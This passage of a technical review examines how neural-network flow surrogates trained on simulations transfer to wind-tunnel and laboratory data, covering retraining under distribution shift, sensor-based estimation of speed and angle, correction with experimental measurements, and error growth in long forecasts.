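They compared a large convolutional network, adapted from the image classifier AlexNet, with a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one. They used 72% of each dataset for training, 18% for validation and 10% for testing. With 128 simulations in total, every network was too inaccurate for practical use. With 256, the large network's average error fell to about 0.1 degrees or 0.1 m/s, and more data barely reduced it further. The small network improved more gradually and nearly matched the large one's accuracy at 1,024 simulations. The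 fully connected network's average error never fell below 1 degree or 1 m/s.

More pressure points did not reliably reduce error. They lowered the large network's angle error with 256 simulations but raised the small network's errors with 1,024.

The network's angle errors were largest near the lowest speeds and angles, and at high angles below 55 m/s, where the flow separates from the surface. Separation leads to stall, so some of the largest errors occurred in conditions where a backup sensor would matter most.

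### Retraining after three kinds of shift

After the initial training, Yılmaz and Bekemeyer froze the convolutional layers and retrained the last two layers on new data. They give most errors only as orders of magnitude. For each shift, they report retraining errors for only one amount of new data, so the results don't show how few new samples would be enough.

| Change | Simulations in first training | Samples in retraining | Error on the new data | Error on the old data after retraining |
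| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other turbulence model | 1,024 | 1,024 | Up to ten times the original error before retraining, close to the original error afterwards | Up to ten times higher |
| Wider range | 512 | 1,024, half of them old | Much lower after retraining, by a factor of ten in the small network | Lower in the small network; in the large one, similar for speed and higher for angle |
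| Sensor noise | 1,024 | 10,240, ten noisy copies of each simulation | Much higher than the original error, even after retraining | Higher, and rising with the noise |

Changing the turbulence model is mainly a concept shift. The two models give nearly the same results at low angles and differ most where the flow separates. Before retraining, the angle network remained accurate on the new data except at high angles. The speed network lost accuracy, probably because estimating speed requires very precise pressures. An error of 0.1 m/s at 55 m/s corresponds to a change of only 0.4% in the pressure differences, and two turbulence models can easily differ by that much.

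Retraining brought the error back to about 0.1, but it used 1,024 new simulations, as many as the first training. A network trained from scratch on the new simulations would probably have done about as well. Yılmaz and Bekemeyer don't report this control, so the experiment does not show that pretraining saves data. Pretraining did save computing time. For the angle, retraining took 22 seconds instead of 59 in the small network, and 36 instead of 154 in the large one. Yılmaz and Bekemeyer consider even these times too slow for learning in real time.

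To test a wider range, the simulations were sorted by angle or speed, and the network was trained only on the lower half. For the angle, it trained on roughly −15 to 1 degrees and had to extrapolate up to 17. This resembles a case where a solver fails to converge at high angles that the real wing still reaches. The network's errors grew with the angle, and retraining on both halves reduced them greatly. However, the large network became less accurate at the angles it had originally learned, even though they made up half the retraining data.

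Yılmaz and Bekemeyer suggest that the small network adapted better because it retrained a larger share of its weights, 98.7% compared with 70.4%. This explanation is doubtful because the layer sizes they list show that the large network retrained more weights in total, 16.8 million compared with 4.7 million. The position of the frozen layers may matter more. The retrained layers in the small network receive the output of the convolutions directly, but in the large network that output first passes through a frozen fully connected layer, and the retrained layers cannot recover anything it discards.

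A fourth experiment, in which networks trained to estimate the angle were retrained to estimate the speed using the same simulations, supports this reading. Retraining only the last layer barely helped. With two layers retrained, the small network came close to one trained for speed from scratch, but the large network's error was still about ten times that of a large network trained from scratch. This is a clear case of negative transfer. Estimating the angle does not require preserving the overall scale of the pressure curve, so the frozen layers may have removed most of the information about speed.

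### Why noise can defeat retraining of the last layers

For the noise experiment, Yılmaz and Bekemeyer added independent random errors, averaging zero, to all 75 pressures. They concluded that retraining was ineffective. Some of the resulting error is unavoidable because noise destroys information, but the frozen layers may also have increased it.

In an invented example, two pressure taps read p₁ = 0.10 × angle and p₂ = 0.08 × angle. Without noise, a network can recover the exact angle as either 50 × (p₁ − p₂) or (p₁ + p₂) / 0.18, so its error on clean training data would be the same with both formulas.

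If each tap has noise of typical size 0.01, the noise in both the sum and the difference is about 0.014. Calculating the angle from the difference multiplies this noise by 50, for a typical error of 0.71 degrees, while using the sum multiplies it by only 5.6, for an error of 0.08 degrees. If the frozen layers pass on only the difference, the retrained layers cannot recover the sum. They can at best move every estimate slightly towards the average angle. For angles spread evenly between 0 and 12 degrees, this lowers the error only from 0.71 to 0.69 degrees, however many noisy samples the engineer collects.

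Convolutional layers are good at detecting differences between neighbouring points, and Yılmaz and Bekemeyer think that local changes in pressure are important for finding the angle. In their turbulence experiment, networks retrained on the second turbulence model were inaccurate on the first, with no clear pattern across angles and speeds. If the pressures from the two models really are nearly identical at low angles, small pressure differences must have changed the output a lot.

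Retraining the early layers as well, or including noise in the first training, would let the network learn to average over many taps. Yılmaz and Bekemeyer tested neither, but they propose Bayesian neural networks, which treat each weight as uncertain, to reduce overfitting to noise. Without the error of a network trained from scratch on noisy data, we can't tell how much accuracy was lost because of the frozen layers and how much because of the noise itself.

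### From simulation to a turbine blade in a tunnel

In *Transfer Learning Approach to Predicting Operating Conditions During Wind Tunnel Tests*, a conference paper presented in July 2025, Yılmaz and Bekemeyer trained a convolutional network only on CFD simulations of the tip of a wind turbine blade. They then froze several layers and retrained the others only on wind-tunnel data. The data streamed in during the experiment, and the network made predictions in real time while it continued to learn.

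The paper's abstract calls this a successful demonstration of feasibility but gives no error figures. It shows that the procedure can run during a test, but not how accurate the network was or whether the simulations helped. *Aerodynamic and aeroacoustic wind tunnel measurements on original wind turbine blade tip* (Hu, Le Floch and colleagues, including Yılmaz, 2025) describes tests that probably belong to the same campaign. The researchers combined small pressure sensors on the blade tip with online predictions and aim to use a prototype in DLR's research wind park.

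Learning from a stream creates a problem for a backup sensor because, in a tunnel, the network's target values come from the instruments it is supposed to back up. If the angle instrument drifts by 1 degree and the network keeps learning from it, the network will drift too. The two will then agree, and a voting system will count their agreement as confirmation. Engineers could avoid this by stopping the learning before they use the network as a check, or by training it only on data from freshly calibrated instruments.

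The true flow speed and angle of attack are much harder to determine on a working turbine than in a wind tunnel. Ashton and colleagues note that engineers can hardly control variations in the flow outside a tunnel. *An aerodynamic measurement system to improve the efficiency of wind turbine rotor blades* (2025) reports that the pressure distribution on a 7 kW turbine in the field could change significantly within a single rotation. A network trained on steady simulations would receive data there from conditions that neither the simulations nor a steady tunnel test covered.

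### Speed and angle from vibrations inside a cone

A network trained on measurements avoids the simulator's errors. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) at Sandia National Laboratories describe such a network in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*. They wanted to estimate flow speed and angle of attack without a probe in the flow, because a probe can be hard to fit to a vehicle and can disturb the air it measures.

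The test object was a hollow steel cone about half a metre long, in air moving at five or eight times the speed of sound. Turbulence in the thin layer of air next to the cone shakes its shell. A row of 48 piezoelectric tiles glued to the inside turns this vibration into voltages, which are recorded 250,000 times a second. A convolutional network with about 200,000 weights takes 16 milliseconds of these signals at a time. When the cone is at an angle to the flow, the network outputs the velocity along the cone's axis, v_x, and across it, v_y, which give the angle of attack as arctan(v_y / v_x).

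The data come from 16 tunnel runs of 16 seconds each, seven at zero angle of attack and nine at other angles. The team held back the middle 1.6 seconds of every run for testing and used the rest for training and validation. They smoothed the network's output by taking the median of six consecutive estimates, which reduced the output from 62.5 to 10.4 values a second.

| Error on the middle segments | Mean | 90th percentile | Largest |
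| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed at zero angle, raw | 2.68 m/s | 7.15 m/s | 13.6 m/s |
| Speed at zero angle, smoothed | 2.27 m/s | 5.97 m/s | 8.51 m/s |
| Speed in the other runs, raw | 2.82 m/s | 4.98 m/s | 93.9 m/s |
| Speed in the other runs, smoothed | 1.90 m/s | 3.70 m/s | 7.25 m/s |
| Angle, raw | 0.50° | 1.13° | 4.00° |
| Angle, smoothed | 0.44° | 1.04° | 1.59° |

The mean speed error at zero angle was about 0.2% of the speed, but the network did worse when conditions changed during a run. Before smoothing, the mean speed error was below 2.5 m/s in all four steady runs at zero angle and between 2 and 6 m/s in the three runs with changing speed. Angle errors were clearly lower in the runs that held the cone at 9 degrees than in those that swept through several angles.

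Smith and colleagues then enlarged the test segment from 10% to 50% of each run and retrained the network five times at each size. The error did not rise systematically in the steady runs, but it generally rose in the changing runs, most of all in the one where speed changed fastest, because the training data now lacked more of the intermediate speeds and angles.

### Why the middle of a run is an easy test

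In a steady run, the correct answer in the middle is the same as at the beginning and end. A network could therefore score well without learning how speed affects vibration, by recognising the run, perhaps from the shell's temperature or leftover electrical interference, and returning that run's average speed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the network may partly rely on such signatures. The changing runs are therefore better evidence that it learned something about the flow, even though its errors there are larger. At Mach 8, for example, it followed the angle well as the cone moved from 6 to 3 degrees, a movement that was not in the training data.

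The invented pressure tap shows that this kind of test can miss large errors. Suppose temperature shifts the reading by a different constant amount in each run, typically 0.05. A network that can recognise each run learns to subtract its shift, so its error on the middle segments is close to zero. In a new run, it cannot infer the shift, and its typical error is 0.5 degrees. Testing on more segments from the old runs would not reveal this error. For estimating error on new runs, the cone study has only 16 independent samples, even though its test segments contain 1,600 short windows.

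Other studies show how much errors can grow under conditions absent from the training data. *Sparse surface pressure-based reconstruction of the flow around a thick airfoil* (Bucquet, Braud and Podvin, 2025) used training data from angles of attack 1 to 2 degrees apart. The largest error was 2.9% for new moments at those angles and 6.6% for angles between them. *On the Generalization Properties of Deep Learning for Aircraft Fuel Flow Estimation Models* (2024) reports a larger difference. Its errors were below 1% for aircraft types in the training data and around 10% for new types, even after noise added during training had made the network more robust. The error tended to be larger the more a new type differed from the most similar type in the training data.

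Smith and colleagues recommend training on some runs and testing on others, but they have not yet done this. Their existing data would allow a simple first version. Two of the zero-angle runs have the same description (Mach 8, low Reynolds number, steady), and so do two of the runs that sweep through several angles. Training on one run from each pair and testing on the other would show how much the network depends on recognising the run, without also testing it on new conditions.

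Even a good result on new runs in one tunnel would not show how well the network copes with changes to conditions that stay fixed there. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's textbook chapter *Wind Tunnel Testing* says that reliable results depend as much on knowing the facility as on the measurements. The cone's vibration probably depends partly on its mounting, which would differ in another tunnel and be absent in flight. *A Narwhal-Inspired Sensing-to-Control Framework for Small Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2025) reports a cue specific to the test set-up. The aircraft's wing sensors sat close to a gust generator, and their readings varied systematically with the generator's angle. Adding these readings reduced the error in estimated forces and moments by 25 to 30%, but without further structure the network also attributed some effects of a control flap to the wing pressures.

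The reference speed in the cone study also depends on the tunnel, because the operators calculated it from the nozzle's calibration and the air temperature instead of measuring it directly. The calculated speed could have a systematic error of about 7%. At roughly 1,100 m/s, this is more than 70 m/s, over 30 times the network's mean error. If the reference is 7% too high, the network learns speeds that are 7% too high, and tests in the same tunnel can't reveal the error because they use the same reference. In a second tunnel with an accurate reference, the network's estimates would then be wrong by more than 70 m/s, even if the cone vibrated in exactly the same way.

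## Correcting simulation-trained flow models with a few experiments

A surrogate predicts a whole flow field, but a laboratory can usually measure only part of one, such as a few angles of attack, a single quantity, or the first moments of a flow. Three recent studies used such measurements to correct networks trained on simulations. The value of this approach depends on how much the measurements improve the network's predictions of what wasn't measured. None of the three teams trained the same network from scratch on the measurements alone, so their results don't show how much the simulations contributed.

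### Paint measurements on an aircraft wing

Pressure-sensitive paint glows less brightly where the air pressure is higher, so a camera can measure the pressure over most of a wing at once. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an aircraft surrogate on 2,300 simulations, froze its weights, and then used public measurements from such paint to correct it. The correction is a network with 140,289 weights that takes as input 384 of the surrogate's internal features at each small cell of the wing's surface.

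The paint data cover nine angles between 0 and 4 degrees at each of two speeds, Mach 0.70 and 0.85 (0.70 and 0.85 times the speed of sound). The paper's main text treats 1.5 and 3.0 degrees as withheld test angles, but according to the appendix, the team used the 1.5-degree data for validation, which normally guides choices such as training settings. Strictly, this leaves two test measurements, one at 3.0 degrees for each speed.

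The table gives R² for the corrected surrogate and for interpolation between the paint measurements at neighbouring angles.

| Mach number and angle | Interpolation, raw data | Interpolation, aligned data | Corrected surrogate | Average error of corrected surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70, 1.5° (validation) | 0.743 | 0.849 | 0.940 | 0.059 |
| 0.85, 1.5° (validation) | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.922 | 0.069 |
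| 0.70, 3.0° (test) | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.966 | 0.065 |
| 0.85, 3.0° (test) | 0.655 | 0.756 | 0.952 | 0.070 |

The average errors are in units of the pressure coefficient, which varied by 2.4 to 2.8 over the wing. They are small compared with that range, but the corrected surrogate's average error was still above 0.05, the difference the team used to mark areas of notable error. Weighting each cell by its area gives average errors of 0.046 to 0.061.

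The paper shows the surrogate's errors before correction only in plots, where the correction clearly moves the predicted pressures towards the measured ones at Mach 0.85. The numerical gains it reports are all relative to interpolation, so they don't measure how much of the simulation's error the correction removed.

The paint measurements come on a grid without physical coordinates, so the team reconstructed each point's position, transferred the pressures to the simulation's mesh and smoothed them statistically. This alignment alone raised the R² of interpolation by 0.10 to 0.16. The test pressures went through the same processing, so an alignment error could affect both the training and test data and go undetected.

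### Why interpolation blurs a shock

A shock is an abrupt rise in pressure, and its position on the wing changes with the angle of attack. Suppose the pressure coefficient jumps from −1.0 to −0.4 at 50% of the wing's chord (the distance from front to back) at one measured angle, and at 60% at the next. Halfway between the two angles, the real jump is at 55%. Averaging the two measurements gives two smaller jumps, at 50% and 60%, with a false plateau of −0.7 between them that is wrong by 0.3 everywhere.

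The surrogate was trained on simulated shocks at many positions, so its features probably help the correction move a shock instead of blending two. This would explain why the advantage over interpolation was largest at Mach 0.85 and 3.0 degrees. But interpolation also did rather poorly at Mach 0.70, where shocks are weaker, so shock movement is probably only part of the explanation.

An older way of combining simulations and measurements has the same trouble with shocks. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) extracts a set of typical patterns from many simulated fields and describes any new field as a weighted sum of them:

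p(x) ≈ a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + a_Kφ_K(x)

Here p is the pressure at position x, the φ are the patterns and the a are their weights. In the "gappy" version, engineers choose the weights that best fit the few measured points, and the weighted sum then gives the pressure everywhere else. *Fusing wind-tunnel measurements and CFD data using constrained gappy proper orthogonal decomposition* (Mifsud, Vendl and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to combine a very limited set of wind-tunnel pressures with simulations. Because each pattern is fixed in place, a sum of a few patterns can't move a shock along the wing without blurring it.

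Barklage and Bekemeyer (2025), in *Fusing CFD and measurement data using transfer learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They trained a fully connected network on simulations, which have high spatial resolution, and then retrained a small part of it on measurements, which are sparse but more accurate. They report significant improvements over POD, with more physically realistic solutions near nonlinearities, where linear methods perform poorly.

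Unlike the paint correction, their approach changes the simulation-trained network itself, but the type of measurement matters more than this difference. Two pressure taps at 40% and 60% of the chord give the same readings whether the shock lies at 45% or 55%. If retraining on those readings moves the predicted shock, the new position comes from patterns in the simulations, not the measurements. Paint covers the gap between the taps, so it can correct the position directly.

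### Wing bending and other inputs the correction lacks

The withheld angles test only interpolation, and the simulations cover only two speeds. The paper describes them as spanning Mach 0.70 to 0.85, but the appendix lists 1,130 at Mach 0.70, 1,132 at Mach 0.85 and none in between. A prediction for Mach 0.78 would therefore not be based on any simulations or measurements at that speed.

The form of the correction also affects predictions outside the measured range. Classical methods add a correction to the simulated value, and an engineer can make it shrink to zero far from any measurement, so that the model returns the simulated value there. Kulkarni and colleagues' network predicts the measured pressure directly. This lets it learn corrections of any form, but no term keeps its output close to the simulation at an unfamiliar speed or for a new wing shape. The surrogate trained on wings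 with varying sweep, twist and proportions, but the paint data come from a single shape.

Part of the learned correction is specific to the tunnel test. The simulated wing is rigid, while the real model bends under load. Earlier measurements on this aircraft model found that the wing tip rose by about 25 mm and twisted by about half a degree at the Mach 0.85 design point. The twist lowers the local angle of attack near the tip, and the difference between simulation and measurement grows from the wing root to the tip. Kulkarni and colleagues think that bending contributes to this difference, but their method can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

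Bending is roughly proportional to the lift coefficient times the dynamic pressure, ½ρV², where ρ is the air's density and V its speed. In a pressurised tunnel at the same Mach number and angle, but with air twice as dense, the wing would bend about twice as much. The corrected surrogate would still return the same pressures, because the correction receives only the Mach number, the angle and the surrogate's features, none of which would change. This is a concept shift caused by an unmeasured variable, and monitoring the inputs could not reveal it.

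### Density images of air flowing over a ramp

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Simulation and Experiment Data for Hypersonic Flow Field Prediction*, tried to correct quantities they had not measured. They studied air flowing at several times the speed of sound along a flat plate and up a ramp. The ramp produces shocks, and a bubble of reversed flow can form at the corner. Velocity is hard to measure at these speeds because the tracer particles used in particle image velocimetry (PIV) don't follow the flow faithfully. Schlieren images are easier to obtain. They show where changes in density bend light crossing the flow, so shocks appear as sharp lines.

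The team, mostly at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, ran 112 simulations, using 89 for training, 13 for validation and 10 for testing. Their networks predict two velocity components, pressure and density from the flow conditions and geometry. The experiments cover ten conditions, six at Mach 4 and four at Mach 6. All have schlieren images, each averaged over 300 frames, and those at Mach 4 also have pressure readings from a row of 14 surface sensors.

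In one experiment, the team trained the networks on simulations and measurements together. For a convolutional network, adding the measurements lowered the average pressure error by 12.6% (from 0.01255 to 0.01096, with every quantity scaled from 0 to 1) and the density error by 7.4%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives these reductions as the final errors. More importantly, the errors were measured on the ten simulated test cases, not on a real flow. If the network had learned from the measurements how reality differs from the simulator, its predictions should if anything have moved away from the simulated values. The added data may have only reduced overfitting. The improvement could also be chance, since the team reports no repeated runs.

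For fine-tuning, some layers of a network trained only on simulations were frozen, and the rest were trained on schlieren images alone. At Mach 4 and a ramp angle of 10 degrees, the fine-tuned network's surface pressure curve was closer to the measurements than the same network's curve before fine-tuning. The simulation itself differs from the experiment at this angle, although it matched well at 6 degrees.

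This is a useful test because fine-tuning used no pressure data. The team does not state which images it used, so the network may have trained on the image from this condition, but it had not trained on the measured pressure. The evidence is still thin, with curves for only one condition and no error figures. The fine-tuned curve also has small oscillations where the network's image patches meet. The network trained on simulations and measurements together fitted the measured pressure less well, even though its training data included sensor pressures at Mach 4.

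There was no velocity measurement to compare with, so the team checked one Mach 6 condition against a reference flow field. The overall structure agreed, but some local details did not. They attribute these local differences to differences between the experiment and the simulation, such as surface roughness and disturbances in the incoming air. That is possible, but without measured velocities nobody can tell whether a local difference is a correction or a new error.

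Jia and colleagues also credit fine-tuning with adding real-world effects to the pressure prediction. But the air temperature was 59 or 71 kelvin in the experiments and between 100 and 150 in the simulations, and the Reynolds number was outside the simulated range in nine of the ten experiments. The network was therefore extrapolating before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the images may have corrected errors from this covariate shift, whether or not the network also learned the effects of roughness or disturbances.

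### What an image of density can correct in pressure

During this fine-tuning, the training error depends only on density. The predicted pressure and velocity can change only because they share layers with the density output. In the simulations, density and pressure both jump at a shock, so the shared features probably include the shock's position. If an image shows that the shock is further upstream than the model predicted, correcting that feature moves the jump in every field. Density images are therefore well suited to correcting errors in shock position.

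For a less favourable case, suppose a network calculates density as h₁ + h₂ and pressure as h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are shared features. The image shows that the density at one point in the flow should be 0.2 higher. Gradient descent raises both features by 0.1, which corrects the density and leaves the pressure unchanged. But if h₁ alone was 0.2 too low, the pressure should have risen by 0.2, and if h₂ alone was 0.2 too low, the pressure should have fallen by 0.2. The density is the same in either case, so it can't show which pressure is right.

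Correcting the density does not fully correct the pressure if the temperature is also wrong, because pressure in an ideal gas is proportional to density times temperature. If the real air near the surface is 10% hotter than the network, trained on simulations, predicts, even a perfectly corrected density gives a pressure about 9% too low.

The team rescaled each image so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. A flow with twice the density everywhere would give the same rescaled image, so the images can correct the pattern of the density but not its overall level. They also cover only the middle part of the flow.

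There may also be a problem with how the team obtained density from the images. As the paper explains, the brightness of a schlieren image shows the density gradient, so adding up the brightness from bottom to top should give the density. According to the paper's equations, however, the team treated the vertical gradient of the brightness as the density gradient and added that up, which returns roughly the original brightness. Across a shock, the density rises and stays high, while the brightness returns to its background level. Unless the published equations leave out a step, the network trained on a map of where the density changes rather than on the density. Such a map could still help it place the shocks, which may be why the surface pressure improved.

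Another way to link the quantities is to build the equations of flow into training. A physics-informed network is penalized wherever its outputs break those equations, so a measured velocity also constrains the pressure. *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) applies this to limited PIV data and reconstructs all the mean-flow quantities, inside and outside the measured region. The link is only as good as the equations, which need a turbulence model to describe the mean of a turbulent flow. The paper also reports that Steinfurth and colleagues (2024) improved their predictions by greatly reducing the weight of the physics penalty. However, they had plentiful velocity data, and the penalty matters more when there are fewer measurements.

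### Walrus on laboratory turbulence

When a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one, small disturbances at the boundary grow into falling spikes and rising bubbles, and the fluids mix. This is called the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. After the early stages, the thickness h of the mixed layer grows approximately as

h = 2αAgt²

where g is the acceleration of gravity, t is time and A is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. The coefficient α measures how fast the layer grows. Most laboratory experiments give about 0.06 to 0.07, while idealised simulations give about 0.02 to 0.03. A laboratory layer with α = 0.06 is therefore three times as thick as a simulated one with α = 0.02 at the same time.

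Researchers have debated the cause of this gap for decades. The leading explanation is that experiments start with larger disturbances. In a typical experiment, pulling out the barrier between the fluids creates swirls much wider than the fine ripples that start an idealised simulation. Wide disturbances grow quickly from the start, whereas fine ones first have to merge into larger structures. Other explanations are that salt diffuses far more slowly in water than the dissolved substance does in most simulations, and that numerical errors smear the simulated boundary between the fluids.

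In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026) tested whether Walrus, trained only on simulations, could predict the laboratory growth. They took a version whose pretraining had excluded this instability and fine-tuned it on ten vertical slices from a single three-dimensional simulation. They used slices from two other simulations for validation and testing. The network receives two frames of concentration and velocity, predicts the next frame, and continues from its own predictions.

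The laboratory data are six slices through a tank half a metre long. A fluorescent dye shows the concentration and PIV gives the velocity. Three of the slices served as the test set.

When the network started from simulated frames, α settled near 0.02. When the same network started from laboratory frames, with no training on laboratory data, α rose into the range of the laboratory measurements, about 0.06 to 0.07. Without fine-tuning on simulated slices, Walrus produced unstable forecasts from the same laboratory frames, so its general pretraining was not enough.

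The zero-shot forecast did not match the early part of the experiments. The team then fine-tuned the network on two laboratory slices, validated it on one and tested it on the same three as before. To keep the changes small, they used update steps 50 times smaller than in the previous training stage. After fine-tuning, the forecast matched the early and middle parts of the experiments much more closely, and its late growth rate stayed about the same. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no error figures from before or after fine-tuning.

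### Why this transfer worked

For this network, the gap in α may be mainly a covariate shift, even though it looks like a large sim-to-real gap. The network predicts how the flow changes from one frame to the next, rather than α itself, and the same equations of motion govern that change in the tank and in the simulation. The starting state differs most, and the network receives it as an input. If large swirls cause the faster growth, they are already visible in the laboratory frames.

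In the wing correction, by contrast, nothing in the inputs describes how far the wing has bent. The early part of the tank experiment has the same problem. Removing the barrier takes about four seconds, and the first two frames cover only the start of the removal. After that, the barrier keeps stirring the fluid but doesn't appear in the network's input, and the simulations contained no barrier. This explains why the zero-shot forecast failed early on and why two laboratory samples helped there.

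Another test by the same team fits this account. They gave a three-dimensional version of the network a starting state with a stably layered background density, which slows mixing. The network had never trained on such a flow, but it correctly predicted slower growth of the mixed layer, although it somewhat underestimated the slowing at late times. Here too, the starting concentrations contained the cause of the change. The team compared the predictions with a simulation, not an experiment.

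Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that their result is independent evidence for the leading explanation of the gap in α. It supports that explanation, but less strongly than a direct experiment would. Besides large-scale structure, the laboratory frames differ from the simulated ones in noise, measurement artefacts and the effects of the tank walls, any of which might make a network predict faster mixing. The unspecialised Walrus also failed on the laboratory frames, but this doesn't rule out those other causes, since it could not forecast the instability from simulated frames either.

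The team could test the physical explanation further by filtering the large swirls out of the laboratory frames and checking whether α falls back towards 0.02. They could also run a simulation with large swirls added and compare the network's growth rate with the simulated one. Other researchers have started simulations from realistic laboratory conditions and obtained growth rates closer to the measured ones, so the explanation does not depend on Walrus.

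### How much three test samples can support

The small test set limits the claim about reliability more than the claim about physics. Suppose the three test slices came from independent experiments and the forecast succeeded in each. If the true success rate were 37%, three successes would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so they can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that the network fails in more than half of all experiments.

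The slices may not be independent. The paper says they come from three-dimensional laboratory measurements but does not state whether they come from six separate runs. Slices from a single run would share the same barrier removal, which the paper identifies as the main source of differences between runs. Fine-tuning on two of them could then fit the network to that one removal, and the other slices would not test whether the correction works on a new run.

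The team trained versions that start from one, two or three frames. All three predicted faster growth for the laboratory data, which is reassuring. But the main results use two frames, the setting that agreed best with these same test samples, and this adds a little more doubt.

Agreement in α is also a limited success. The team calculates α from the thickness h and its growth speed ḣ, as α = ḣ²/(8Agh). Because the speed is squared, overestimating ḣ by 10% raises α by 21%, so matching α is harder than matching the thickness. But α is one number for a whole flow, and many patterns of bubbles and spikes could give the same value. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore compare late growth rates and don't claim to predict where each bubble will be.

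### Accurate next steps and unstable forecasts

A network that predicts the next frame well can still produce a useless long forecast, because its errors feed back into its inputs during a rollout. As a simple model, suppose that each step adds a new error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by a factor a:

e_(t+1) = a × e_t + 0.01

With a = 0.95, the error is 0.08 after ten steps and 0.20 after ninety. With a = 1.05, it is 0.13 after ten steps and 15.9 after ninety. Both networks have an error of 0.01 after one step, because a one-step test measures only the error added in that step, not how earlier errors grow or shrink.

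Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, measured this growth for six networks on six sets of simulated data, four of them from RealPDEBench. They trained or fine-tuned each network on four amounts of data, which gave 144 combinations. For each, they compared the average error over frames 10 to 20 with the average from frame 10 to the end of the forecast, usually frame 100. They divided the error by the variation within the true field, so a network that predicted the field's average everywhere would score about 1.

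The error was larger over the longer period in 140 of the 144 combinations, with a median increase of 2.04 times. The number of combinations with an error below 1 fell from 104 to 53. No error exceeded 10 over the short period, but 12 errors did over the long one. The largest error came from GPhyT, a pretrained transformer, on the controlled cylinder. After fine-tuning on 16 simulated flows, its error was 0.52 over the short period and about 10¹² over the long one.

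More training data did not remove the problem. With the largest amount of data common to all the networks, the error still grew in all 36 combinations, by a median factor of 2.91. The results for the plain cylinder show that short-term error can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the longer forecast.

| Network, trained on 64 simulated cylinder flows | Error, frames 10 to 20 | Error, frames 10 to 100 |
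| --- | --- | --- |
| FNO, no pretraining | 0.0043 | 0.0147 |
| GPhyT, fine-tuned | 0.0054 | 0.6907 |
| Walrus, fine-tuned | 0.0359 | 0.5678 |
| DPOT, fine-tuned | 0.0393 | 0.4999 |
| DeepONet, no pretraining | 0.0425 | 0.0819 |
| Poseidon, fine-tuned | 0.1984 | 0.7187 |

FNO and GPhyT were almost equally accurate over the short period, but GPhyT's error over the full forecast was 47 times FNO's. The networks without pretraining did better on the cylinder, which is unusual. Across all the datasets, Walrus had the lowest long-term error in 16 of 24 comparisons, but its error still grew by a median factor of 2.70.

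A small increase in error can mean that the error was high from the start. VICON, a pretrained network that Park and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, had a median increase of only 1.38 times because its short-term errors were already between 0.77 and 0.99.

All these fields are simulated, including the ones from RealPDEBench, so the benchmark doesn't test the effect of measured noise or the sim-to-real gap. For the RealPDEBench flows, the test set consists of the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers, so it tests extrapolation. On laboratory data, a forecast would start from frames that contain measurement errors, and a network whose a is above 1 would amplify those errors too.

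One practical response is to choose the checkpoint by its accuracy over a long forecast instead of a single step. For five of the six networks in the benchmark, the checkpoint was chosen by one-step validation error. Walrus's was chosen using rollouts of several steps, but its errors still grew, so Park and colleagues do not blame the growth on the choice of checkpoint. For the Rayleigh–Taylor slices, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose the checkpoint whose rollouts best matched the late growth rate in simulated validation data. This favors accuracy in the growth rate, the quantity they wanted to predict, but does not protect against errors in other quantities.

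The right score also depends on what the forecast is for. If a network gets the height and spacing of a regular wave exactly right but predicts it half a period late, every crest falls where a trough should be. The error in Park and colleagues' measure is then 2, which is worse than predicting the average everywhere. An engineer could still use such a forecast to estimate the average load on a structure, but not to time a control action.

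## Separating changes of shape, solver and flow physics

A real experiment usually differs from its simulation in several ways at once. Kulkarni and colleagues, for example, couldn't separate the effect of wing bending from the other causes of their surrogate's errors. Researchers can separate such effects in simulation by training a network on one set of simulations, changing only the shapes or only the turbulence model, and testing the network on the new set.

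The inputs in these studies have no sensor noise, and the reference values come from the second solver, so the results don't reflect miscalibration, instrument drift or other measurement errors. The studies test how well a network performs when the flow changes, which is only part of the sim-to-real gap.

The cleanest design splits the range of a single input. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) does this for four industrial tasks, including hot metal rolling and electronics cooling. For each task, it keeps the solver fixed and divides the simulations into source and target sets by the most influential parameter. The parameters fully determine each result, so this is a pure covariate shift.

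Keum and Warey (2026) isolated a change of shape in *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning*. They simulated 511 variants of five vehicle families at General Motors, using the same solver, meshing scheme and boundary conditions. They then pretrained a surrogate on four families and tested it on the fifth. For one large SUV, its drag predictions had an R² of −5.27 and a mean error of 76 newtons. On the families it had trained on, the mean error was below 8 newtons, about 2% of the drag.

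They then fine-tuned on 20 simulations of the new family. The R² for pressure drag averaged 0.40 when they retrained all the weights, −3.54 when they retrained only the last layers, and 0.85 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction, giving W + sBA, where A and B are thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. For a 512 × 512 matrix, this cuts the trainable weights from 262,144 to 65,536.

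Full fine-tuning may have failed in Keum and Warey's tests simply because it needed larger update steps or more of them. On another large SUV, the R² rose from −1.09 to 0.34 to 0.65 as they raised the learning rate (the size of the steps) tenfold, and they tried no higher rate. They conclude instead that full fine-tuning fails because it leaves the network too much freedom.

### New airfoils, with and without transition

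Air close to a wing often flows in smooth layers at first and turns turbulent further back. Many RANS simulations leave out this transition and treat that air as turbulent from the leading edge. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between simulations with and without the transition to separate a change of shape from a change of modelled physics.

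| Dataset | Airfoils | Transition | Training simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Conventional | Left out | 254,909 |
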